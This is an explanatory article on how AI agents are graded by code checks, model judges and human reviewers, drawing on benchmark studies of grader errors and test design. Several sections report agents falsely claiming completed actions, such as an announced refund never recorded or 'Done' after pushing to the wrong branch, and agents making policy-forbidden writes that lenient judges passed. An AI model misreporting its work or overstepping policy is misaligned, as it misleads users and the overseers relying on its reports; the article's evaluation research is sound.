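# How AI agents are graded by code, by models and by people

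## What is graded, and the three kinds of grader

An AI agent is a language model, together with the software around it, that works toward a goal over many steps by calling tools, which are functions that let it search the web, query a database, edit a file or send a message. In an evaluation, the agent attempts a task and a grader scores its performance. Developers use evaluations to compare models, catch faults before release and check whether a change made an agent better or worse. The results depend on both the agent and the grader.

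Much of the vocabulary comes from *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide that engineers at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026. A *task* is one test case with fixed inputs and a definition of success. Each attempt at a task is a *trial*. A *grader* scores some aspect of a trial and can be a program, a language model or a person. A task can have several graders, and a grader can contain several *assertions*, which are statements about the trial that the grader marks true or false.

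### What happens in a trial

An agent runs in a loop, which *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) describes step by step. The model receives the conversation so far and picks an action. The surrounding software executes the action and adds the result to the conversation, and the model picks again. In the paper's experiments, the loop ended when the agent called a "finish" tool with its answer or ran out of time. In a trial, an agent that books flights might look up the customer's profile, search for flights on the date, read the fare rules, ask the customer to choose, create the reservation, charge the card and write a confirmation.

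A chatbot's single reply is easier to grade than an agent's work because the grader has only one text to assess and nothing else has happened. In the booking trial, a misread fare rule at the third step carries into every later step. The steps also change things outside the conversation, so an agent's mistake can alter a database or set off a payment. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) point out in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* that a chatbot's false statement stays in the text, where the user can ignore or correct it.

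An agent can also usually complete a task correctly in more than one way. For example, it could search for flights before opening the customer's profile and do no harm. Anthropic found that checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls was too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers had not thought of. The result can be unexpected too. On a flight-booking problem from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better deal than the expected one, but the evaluation, as written, counted this as a failure.

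The same agent, given the same task twice, may succeed once and fail once. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two software wrappers, ten times per set-up, on 500 real software issues. A set-up's success rate varied between runs by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model always pick its most likely next word, did not remove the variation, and one set-up still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their text, and small early differences grew into different strategies.

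Those figures are averages over 500 tasks, and scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in real business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. Wiedmann and colleagues reran each configuration of their agent five times, and in 42% of configurations the reruns differed on whether the agent finished at all. They estimate that a reliable comparison needs about five runs. One trial is therefore weak evidence about an agent, however good the grader. A later section covers pass@k and pass^k, two ways of scoring repeated trials.

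### Transcript and outcome

A trial produces a *transcript* and an *outcome*. The transcript is the full record of the trial, including messages, tool calls, tool results and any written reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, such as the files on a disk or the rows in a database. In Anthropic's example of the booking agent, the transcript may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

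An agent's final message often doesn't match what it did. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service trials from τ²-bench. In 45% of the failed airline trials and 48% of the failed retail trials, the agent's last message claimed a completed action that had not taken place. In one, the agent announced a $686 refund that was not recorded in the database. The rate was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can also check the state. That may explain the lower rate, but Advani does not draw a firm conclusion from 15 cases in one domain.

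These agents ran on models from late 2025 and early 2026. Newer ones still do this, at varying rates. *CodeActionBench* (2026), in which agents write code to control a robot arm, compared three agent set-ups and found that they claimed success on 15.0%, 34.2% and 26.8% of their failed attempts. False success claims from coding agents can be subtler. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". Nearly everything in the transcript was true, but the agent had pushed to the wrong branch. The pull request it was supposed to update tracked a different one, in the contributor's own copy of the repository, so the work was not delivered.

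A grader that has only the transcript can accept the same false claim. Advani asked five language models, under several prompts, to tell false claims of success from real successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, no combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65. The models gave credit for confident closing language whether or not the action had happened. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may do better, but the result of a query to the reservations table does not depend on how the agent words its closing message.

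But the outcome does not show everything worth grading. If a support agent issues the correct refund without first verifying the customer's identity, the refunds table will still look right. Only the transcript shows that the agent skipped this step and what tone it took.

### Code, models and people

Anthropic divides graders into three kinds, and gives for each the methods, strengths and weaknesses in the table below.

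| Grader | Methods | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-based | Matching text against an expected string or pattern; tests that end in pass or fail; static analysis, which inspects code without running it; checks of the outcome; checks of which tools the agent called and with what parameters; counts of turns and tokens | Fast, cheap, objective, reproducible, easy to debug; can verify a specific condition | Brittle when a valid answer departs from the expected pattern; little nuance; limited on subjective tasks |
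| Model-based | Scoring by a rubric (a written list of criteria); assertions in natural language; choosing the better of two results; comparison with a reference answer; consensus among several judges | Flexible, scalable, captures nuance; handles open-ended tasks and free-form output | Verdicts can vary between runs; costs more than code; needs calibration against human graders |
| Human | Review by subject-matter experts; crowdsourced judgement; spot checks of a sample; A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users; agreement between annotators | Gold-standard quality; matches the judgement of expert users; can calibrate model-based graders | Expensive and slow; often needs access to many experts |

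A language model used as a grader is called a *judge*. Judges, programs and people often grade the same trial. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund task, code checks that the ticket has the status "resolved" and the refund the status "processed". It also checks that the agent called the identity-verification tool, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and took at most ten turns. A judge then grades assertions that no database query could check, for instance that the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration. The sketch has no human grader, but people would check whether the judge's grades for empathy match their own.

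This division is a working convention, and some methods don't fit it neatly. Agreement between annotators checks human grades more than it produces them. Other methods belong to more than one kind. Anthropic puts string matching under code and "reference-based evaluation" under models, but both compare the agent's answer with a stored one. If the stored answer is 96.124991 and the agent gives 96.12, a program can compare the characters and reject the answer, or compare the numbers within a tolerance and accept it. A model judge or a person could make the same comparison by reading both answers.

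Other sources classify grading differently. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) also lists three approaches, but they are for evaluating models in general, and the automated one includes measuring the probability that a model assigns to each option of a multiple-choice question. Microsoft's *Grader*, a page of software documentation, classifies a judge on separate scales, including how deterministic it is, what it costs, whether it uses a reference and whether it covers the whole trial. The three-part division is easy to remember and corresponds roughly to three sizes of budget.

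### False passes and false fails

A grader can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a failed trial that the grader passed, such as a booking trial that a judge passed because of the confirmation message. A *false fail* is a successful trial that the grader failed.

False fails can make an agent's score far lower than its ability warrants. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher found that the grading rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991…, that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks could not be reproduced exactly because they involved randomness. After repairs, and with a less restrictive wrapper around the model, the score was 95%. Because the wrapper also changed, the whole 53-point difference can't be attributed to grading.

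The two kinds of error can also cancel out in the average. Suppose 60 of 100 trials really succeeded, and a grader passes 54 of those 60 and 8 of the 40 failures. It reports a success rate of 62%, which is almost right, although 14 of its 100 grades are wrong. Those errors would matter to anyone using the grades to choose which transcripts to study or to decide which version of an agent handles refunds better.

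A grade can only be called false by comparison with a better one, which in practice usually comes from a person. But people also disagree with each other. For *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether coding agents can work like senior engineers, two engineers independently labelled attempts at five tasks, criterion by criterion. The second engineer agreed with the first on 85% of verdicts, and the model graders agreed with the first on 85–86%. The 85% may overstate how much the engineers agree, because where the model graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own.

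### Cohen's kappa

It is hard to know what to make of a figure like 85% without knowing how often the graders pass things. Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree nearly all the time, even if neither looks at the work. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. Moons and Vandervieren (2025), in *Measuring agreement among several raters*, give the formula as

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

where Po is the observed agreement and Pe the agreement that chance alone would produce. The top line is the agreement achieved beyond chance, and the bottom line is the most that anyone could have achieved beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

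Suppose graders A and B each grade the same 100 trials, each passes 90, and their verdicts fall out like this:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 85 + 5 = 90 trials, so Po is 0.90. If each had handed out passes at random at a rate of 90%, both would pass a given trial with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both would fail it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement Pe is therefore 0.82, and

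κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44.

The drop from 90% agreement to a kappa of 0.44 is reasonable, because B also failed only five of the ten trials that A failed. A third grader that passed every trial without looking at it would also agree with A 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa depends on the mix of trials as well as on the graders. If A and B had each passed half the trials and still agreed on 90%, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80. So kappa is most useful when reported alongside the pass rates.

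### Reliability and validity

A grader is *reliable* if it gives the same grade when it grades the same trial again. It is *valid* if its grades measure what they should. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, tie the two words to two kinds of error, following measurement theory in the social sciences: random error makes a measurement unreliable, and systematic error makes it invalid. (Reliability of the grader is a separate matter from the run-to-run variation of the agent. To test the grader, one grades a single stored trial several times.)

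The program that rejects 96.12 is perfectly reliable, because it will reject 96.12 every time. Judges can also be consistent without being accurate, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found when they tested 21 of them in *Reliability without Validity*. The small model Qwen 3 8B reproduced its own verdicts almost perfectly, with a test-retest score of 0.992, the highest in the study. But its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench, which has 350 items with objectively right answers, was 0.289. Part of what it repeated was a preference tied to the order in which the two answers appeared.

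A more direct test of validity is to change the work and see whether the grade changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven judges that decided whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits, such as reformatting, did not affect the correct verdict, while others, such as deleting a hedge, changed it. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, their verdicts stayed the same under 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed under only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed them. Tests of consistency alone would have missed this failure. The judges graded sentences rather than agent trials, so the percentages may not carry over, but the same test would work on a trial. An evaluator could delete the reservation from the database, leave the transcript as it is, and see whether the grade changes.

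Kappa measures reliability when it compares a judge's first and second passes over the same trials. Agreement between the judge and human graders is evidence of validity, provided that the human grades are themselves valid. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human grades are valid as often as people assume, since studies of generated text have frequently given annotators vague instructions or undefined criteria.

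## Choosing a grader for each part of success

A statement such as "the agent handled the refund correctly" is too broad for one grader. It covers what happened to the money, what the agent did first and what it told the customer, and the evidence for each is in a different place. To design the grading, an evaluator splits success into separate claims, each of which could be true while the others are false. The evaluator then decides what evidence would settle each claim and picks the cheapest grader that has access to it. For that choice, Anthropic recommends code where possible, a model judge where necessary or where flexibility helps, and people sparingly, to validate the rest.

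### Sorting claims by their evidence

*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check from two timestamps whether the disclosure went out in time, but deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgement. Using code to assess materiality does more harm than wasting a model call on the dates, because the program will pass any disclosure that mentions a conflict, and nothing will alert anyone to the mistake.

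A person should do this sorting when writing the task, since models do it badly. Rhodes asked four models to sort 832 conditions taken from regulations, a deployed agent's own rules and other sources. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on regulations, and on the agent's rules they all tended to choose code. Of the conditions that needed judgement, GPT-4o assigned 71% to code, Claude Opus 29%, and a newer reasoning model 92%. These percentages are rough, because only 24 conditions in that set needed judgement and a model supplied the reference labels.

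The grader also has to receive the evidence. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that graded a financial memo from its extracted text and tables. The extraction software had dropped the charts, but the judge marked the items about charts as correct even though it noted that it could not verify them. Programs can also overlook evidence. For each of 38 tasks, the same team changed the most important number in a correct document. None of the 38 checking programs failed the altered document, and 25 still gave it full marks.

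### A refund and its twin

Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery and pays refunds to the original card. Its support agent must verify a customer's identity before opening an order. In one task, an annoyed customer asks for a refund on a $64 kettle that arrived 12 days ago, and the right result is one refund of $64. A second task is identical except that the kettle arrived 47 days ago, so the right result is no refund and a clear explanation.

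Without the twin task, an agent that refunds everyone would get a perfect score. Anthropic had the same problem when it tested web search in its Claude app, so it wrote both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. τ²-bench also has tasks where the agent should act and tasks where it shouldn't. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides its tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must act correctly.

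The claims for the two kettle tasks could be sorted like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Grader | Delivered 12 days ago | Delivered 47 days ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money is right | Refunds table | State check (code) | One refund of $64 to the original card | No refund, and no store credit in its place |
| Nothing else changed | Database before and after | State check (code) | Only the refund and the order's status differ | No differences |
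| The agent verified identity first | Order of tool calls | Transcript check (code) | Verification succeeds before the agent opens the order | The same |
| The customer got a true account | Messages, policy, tool results | Rubric item (judge) | The agent gives the amount and when it will arrive | The agent gives the 30-day limit as the reason and promises no refund |
| The tone was suitable | Messages | Rubric item (judge) | The agent acknowledges the frustration | The same |
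| The case deserved an exception | Whole trial, and knowledge of the shop's practice | Human review | Rarely in question | A support manager decides |

The state checks cover most of what counts as success in the first task. In the twin they are weak on their own, because an agent that crashed at the first message would also leave the database unchanged. Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in office tasks, where agents could submit blank templates or unedited files and still score over 80%. Grading the twin therefore also requires the rubric item about the explanation.

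That item also catches an agent that acts correctly but misstates the policy, such as one that refuses the late refund but gives the limit as 14 days. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) graded trials from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. To catch such cases, its judge grades what the agent did separately from what it said about the policy.

The transcript check covers identity because the shop's policy requires that order of steps. Checks for steps that only seem sensible wrongly fail some runs. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a rule that required a fixed sequence of tool calls caught all 50 planted cases of a wrong tool and flagged no clean runs. But it flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the study's checker passed.

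People spot-check the judge's verdicts, and a support manager decides cases the policy doesn't cover. For example, the customer with the late request might say she reported a fault by phone on day 20. If two managers would decide her case differently, the task isn't ready. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

### The usual mix for four kinds of agent

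Coding, conversational, research and computer-use agents leave different kinds of evidence, so the balance between code and judges differs among them. The table follows Anthropic's account, except for the judge's part in computer use, which comes from *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026). *OpenComputer* generated desktop tasks and found 17 that code could not fully check. In a drawing program, for example, code can confirm that an arrow exists but may not be able to check whether it visibly connects the right two boxes.

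| Agent | Code checks | A judge grades |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Whether tests pass; sometimes static analysis | Code quality; how the agent uses tools and deals with the user |
| Conversational | Final state of the ticket or order; number of turns | Tone, clarity and often whether the agent met the customer's goal |
| Research | Answers to questions with one correct answer, such as a company's quarterly revenue | Whether sources support each claim; whether the report covers the key facts; whether it is coherent |
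| Computer use | Page addresses, files, settings and database contents | Layout and other matters of appearance |

Evaluations of conversational agents usually need a second model to play the customer. Research agents need the most human time to grade, because experts disagree about what counts as a comprehensive report. Anthropic advises checking the model judge against experts' judgments often.

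Anthropic also reports that evaluations of conversational agents typically use judges for both goal completion and communication, because a task such as answering a question can have several correct solutions. This is reasonable for a question about opening hours, but the refunds table in the kettle tasks has only one correct state, and a judge given only the conversation can't check it directly.

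### Four graders on the same 2,160 trials

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) measured what a team loses by relying on the conversation to grade an agent. It tested two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each model ran each task three times under each of four safety set-ups, for a total of 2,160 trials.

Four automated graders scored every trial. The first was τ²-bench's own state check, which compares the final database and the agent's required actions with an expected answer. The second was a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which read the transcript and tool calls and returned pass or fail. The third was the same judge with the company's policy added to its prompt. The last was a rule that passes a trial if the task called for a write (a change to the database) and one occurred, or if it called for none and none occurred.

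The judge graded each trial twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the state check on only 56.2% of trials. It passed 929 of the 1,007 trials that the state check failed, and failed only 17 that the state check passed.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 trials without seeing any grader's verdict or the expected answers. For each trial, they decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the data or leave it alone. They settled disagreements by discussion. The graders' verdicts on the first question compared with these labels as follows. The percentages are shares of all trials, weighted to represent the full 2,160.

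| Grader | Evidence it had | Agreement with people | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Final database, actions, expected answer | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| One-bit rule | Whether a write was due and whether one occurred | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Judge with policy | Transcript, tool calls, policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% |
| Judge | Transcript, tool calls | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

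In 11 of the labelled trials, the agent made a forbidden write. In a typical case, a customer asked an airline's agent to cancel a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the agent cancelled it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the trial. The judge passed all 11 of these trials when it read shortened transcripts and 10 when it read full ones. When it was also given the policy, it passed all 11 with either kind of transcript. The state check and the one-bit rule marked all 11 as failures.

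The rule's perfect score is weak evidence that it works, because the rule tests part of the definition of a forbidden write. Im counted a write as forbidden if the task called for no write, which is what the rule checks, and the annotators thought the decision was wrong. A fairer test is the 53 trials in which the annotators thought the agent had wrongly changed the data or wrongly left it alone. The rule caught 24 of them. Its misses include 25 in which a write was due and did happen, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. In an example from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an airline agent refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100. The one-bit rule would have passed that trial.

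Applying the rule also requires knowing whether the agent should have made a write. τ²-bench specifies this for each task. Im suggests that a company could specify it for each type of request, but that won't always be enough. The two kettle tasks are both refund requests and differ only in delivery date, so the company would also have to put the 30-day limit into code.

### Stronger judges

GPT-4.1 mini is a small model, so Im had two stronger judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, grade the 120 labelled trials from full transcripts. In the table below, a trial is fully correct if the annotators approved it on all three questions.

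| Grader | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Wrong decisions about writes caught (of 53) | Fully correct trials failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 34 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 51 | 40 |
| One-bit rule | 0 | 24 | 2 |
| State check | 0 | 40 | 9 |

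Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol was much better than the smaller judges. It caught more wrong decisions than the one-bit rule but also failed more good trials, and it agreed with people on task correctness about as often as the rule did (73.7% against 76.6%, within the margin of error). It still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 fully correct trials, which would make it useless as a release test.

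Some of that strictness may reflect a difference in standards. The annotators had agreed to judge compliance by the final state and to forgive missteps the agent corrected along the way. A judge given the whole conversation and the rulebook may count those missteps against the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts cost about three cents each, so price was not the obstacle.

The study has clear limits. The agents and judges were all OpenAI models. The agents dated from April 2025, and most of the judging used models of the same generation. The tasks covered only two customer-service domains. Im was one of the two annotators, and the other worked at the same company. Their independent labels agreed well on whether the agent had handled the request correctly (a kappa of 0.69), less well on whether it had been right to write (0.48), and poorly on policy compliance (0.31), even after they met to align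 their criteria.

On policy compliance, none of the four original graders did better than a rule that always answers "compliant". The question "Did the agent follow the policy?" combines dozens of claims. Im proposes turning each clause of the policy into a check on particular events in the trial, which applies the same splitting step to the policy.

Im's safety set-ups also give an example of a grader without access to the evidence. In three of the four set-ups, a model checked each write before it happened. In one retail trial, this model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, in most cases because it found no confirmation of the order's status. The shop's data included the status at character 950 of a tool result, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the model.

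### When the expected answer is open to dispute

A state check is only as reliable as its expected answer. In *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, Cao (2026) found that 7 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench depend on an ambiguous policy clause. One clause lets the agent offer compensation for a delay "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". Agents often took this to mean that a customer who keeps the reservation gets nothing, but the expected answer was to compensate the customer. On one such task, three models failed all 12 of their trials.

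GPT-5, the strongest of the three models, had the largest drop in success rate on the ambiguous tasks. It succeeded in 32.1% of its trials on those tasks and 64.5% on the others, while the other two models dropped only about five points. If the ambiguous tasks were simply harder, one would expect the strongest model to drop least.

The retail policy also has gaps, but Cao found no affected retail tasks because the retail tools reject most invalid actions. The later τ³-bench revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones, but left the policy unchanged. Two tasks that rest on the same clause now have opposite expected answers. Cao recommends clarifying the policy before writing expected answers, and accepting more than one outcome where the policy remains unclear.

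Im used the same set of airline tasks, so some of the trials that the judge passed and the state check failed may have been defensible. Ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the annotators agreed with the state check far more often than with the judge, even though they never saw the expected answers.

### Where code matches people, and where it does not

Wei and colleagues found an even clearer advantage for code. Their OpenComputer has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, with programs that check the results by reading each application's internal state. On 120 completed trials, the programs agreed with human annotators 113 times. A model judge that picked out relevant screenshots, and could request more, agreed with them 95 times. The gap was smaller on individual checklist items, where agreement was 97.3% for the programs and 92.2% for the judge, but tasks average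 about seven items and one wrong item can change the verdict.

The judge had trouble because serious mistakes can be almost invisible in a screenshot. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or edit the wrong field in a half-hidden panel. A program that reads the file finds such errors immediately.

The set-up favoured code in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out the 17 tasks that code could not fully check, and they had used a separate set of trial runs to find and fix errors in their programs. The fixes raised the programs' agreement with people on the 120 trials from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 95 of the 120 trials, or 79.2%, so more than half of the programs' final lead came from debugging.

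In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) found that grading by code was much less accurate. Six experts labelled 1,302 trials from web agents on five existing benchmarks, and the team compared these labels with the verdicts of each benchmark's official rules and of 12 model judges. The rules were right about 83.8% of the trials they passed, but they passed only 55.9% of the trials that the experts considered successful. The best judge was right about only 69.8% of the trials it passed, but it passed 83.1% of the successful ones.

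One task asked for the closest national park to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered in a full sentence that it was Acadia National Park, and the rule failed it because the answer had to be exactly "Acadia National Park". Errors like this lowered every agent's success rate on WebArena, a set of browser tasks:

| Agent's model | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Official rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
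| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The rules scored every agent too low, and the judge scored them all too high. The size of each grader's error varied between agents, so both graders ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, while the experts ranked GPT-4o higher.

### Why the studies point in different directions

The main difference is what the code reads. τ²-bench's state check and OpenComputer's programs look at a database or an application's state, where a correct result usually has one form. WebArena's rules often match text, and a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Matching against a fixed string costs little to run, but it can't reliably determine whether an answer names the right park unless it allows for other wordings. A judge or a more tolerant program is better for that.

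The judges differed less, and were too lenient in both Im's and Lù's studies. *TeamBench* (2026) reports the same pattern in teams of agents, where models checking their teammates' work accepted 49.4% of the failed runs and rejected only 6.6% of the good ones. One cause, as in Advani's tests, is that judges accept the agent's own claims. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column on a page. It opened one in the first row and wrote that this was the right item, and the judge agreed.

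Better evidence can correct much of this leniency. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that writes criteria for the task, then receives the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. On 106 web trials, its agreement with human labels (a kappa of 0.58) was about the same as the agreement between annotators (0.53 to 0.57). It wrongly passed 8% of the failed trials, compared with 60% for an older judge, but it also wrongly failed 31% of the successful ones.

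Using a stronger model with the same evidence helped less. On a second set of 140 trials, switching the older judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut the share of failed trials it marked as successes from 45% to 10%, but raised the share of successful trials it marked as failures from 24% to 44%. In Im's study, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly passed fewer failed trials but rejected more successful ones.

People also apply different standards. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 trials that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful and judged 8 of them failures under their own guidelines. If that proportion holds across the set, some of the trials that the experts passed and the official rules failed were indeed failures.

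## Binary tests and checks of the final state

A binary check is a program that runs after the trial and returns pass or fail. For a coding agent, the check usually runs the code the agent wrote. For an agent that issues refunds or changes settings, the check reads the database or files the agent left behind. These checks give the same result every time if the environment is stable, so their errors come mostly from their writers' inability to foresee every right or wrong answer.

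### Tests for code

SWE-bench, a widely used set of tasks for coding agents, gives the agent a bug report from an open-source Python project and the project's code from before the fix. The grading uses tests from the pull request, the set of changes the project's developers made to fix the bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass before and after the fix, and check that it broke nothing else. The agent sees neither set and succeeds only if every test passes.

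Suppose the shop that sold the kettle has a function that decides whether a customer can still return an item, and a bug report says that it wrongly refuses returns on day 30:

```python
def can_return(days):
    return days < 30
```

The correct fix is to change `<` to `<=`. Here is how that fix and two bad ones would do on three tests:

| Test | Kind | Original code | `days <= 30` | Always `True` | `days <= 35` |
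|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 is accepted | Fail-to-pass | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Day 12 is accepted | Pass-to-pass | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Day 47 is refused | Pass-to-pass | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The fail-to-pass test alone would accept an agent that removed the time limit. The test for day 47 catches that, but none of the tests catches an agent that moved the limit to day 35. A fourth test, checking that the function refuses day 31, would catch it.

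### Fuzz tests and static analysis

A *fuzz test* generates inputs automatically, runs the agent's code and a trusted implementation on each one, and compares the results. Testing `can_return` on every whole number from 0 to 100 would expose the 35-day version, because its results would differ from the trusted implementation's for days 31 to 35.

Testing more complicated code on many inputs doesn't guarantee good coverage. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends varying the type, range and memory layout of the inputs, and making sure that the inputs can affect the output. The function ReLU, for instance, turns every negative number into zero, so code that always returns zero would pass a test that uses only negative numbers.

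KernelBench, which tests how well models write small programs for graphics chips, had a gap of this kind in its fuzz test. The test varied the numbers in the input arrays but never the arrays' shapes or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of published programs and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

*Static analysis* inspects code without running it. Anthropic sketches a task in which the agent must fix a login that an attacker could bypass with an empty password. Two test files check that the login rejects empty and missing passwords. Three tools then check the code: ruff for style problems and common mistakes, mypy for mismatched data types, and bandit for known security weaknesses. These tools can find faults in lines that no test executes, but they don't compare the code with the task's requirements, so all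 three would accept `days <= 35` even if the task specified a different limit.

If the project already has warnings, the check should count only new ones, or every agent will fail for warnings it did not introduce.

### State checks

A *state check* compares the environment after the trial with the end states that count as success. On WebArena, the set of browser tasks, checks inspect the page and its address. For tasks that change data, they also inspect the site's stored data, to confirm that an order exists and not just that the confirmation page appeared. OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, uses scripts to inspect files, application settings, databases and the properties of on-screen elements.

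Zhu and colleagues give three rules for checks of the final state. The allowed end states should include every state a successful agent could reach. The check should cover what the agent was supposed to leave alone as well as what it was supposed to change. The required state should be complex enough that a trivial or random change is unlikely to produce it.

The easiest way to follow the second rule is to copy the whole database before the trial and compare it with the database afterwards. For the two kettle tasks, the check could look like this:

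```python
before = snapshot(db)
run_trial(agent, task)
changes = diff(before, snapshot(db), ignore=["access_log"])

# Task 1: delivered 12 days ago
assert changes == {
    "refunds": [added(order=5521, amount=64.00, to="original_card")],
    "orders":  [edited(id=5521, status=("delivered", "refunded"))],
}

# Task 2: delivered 47 days ago
assert changes == {}
```

An `assert` line fails the trial if its condition is false. In the first task, any difference from the expected list of changes fails the trial, so the evaluator did not have to anticipate specific errors such as refunding $46, refunding the customer twice, paying in store credit or editing somebody else's order.

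The `ignore` list is for rows that the system writes whatever the agent does. If the identity-verification tool logs each lookup and the list omits that log, an agent that verified the customer properly will fail. But the check also misses any unwanted change to an ignored table, so it is safer to name tables one by one than to ignore, say, anything that looks like a log. `added` compares only the order, the amount and the card because the refund's ID and time will differ in every trial.

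If the shop also let its agent refer late returns to a manager, the second task would have two allowed end states (no change or one new referral), and the check should accept either.

The environment also has to stay the same for a check to keep working. OSWorld had tasks on live websites, and its checks located items by their position in the page's code. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section had broken because the sites had changed. The broken tasks lowered one leading open-source agent's measured success rate on that section by 28 percentage points.

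### Tests that are too strict

Developers write the tests in a pull request to confirm that their own fix works, so an agent that fixes the same bug differently may fail them. One SWE-bench task requires the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers' solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the bug report doesn't mention. As OpenAI points out, many valid solutions fail with an import error before the tests start.

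*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives another example, from the web framework Django. A date field crashed when someone submitted an enormous year, and the person who reported the bug asked only that it stop crashing. The test passes only if the field returns exactly the text "0-0-0", so a fix fails if it returns the submitted values, as the field already does with other invalid dates.

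Tests written specially for an evaluation can have the same fault. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although the tests checked only one location. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found tasks in its own benchmark that told the agent to reach a certain score but passed it only if it exceeded that score. On those tasks, models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

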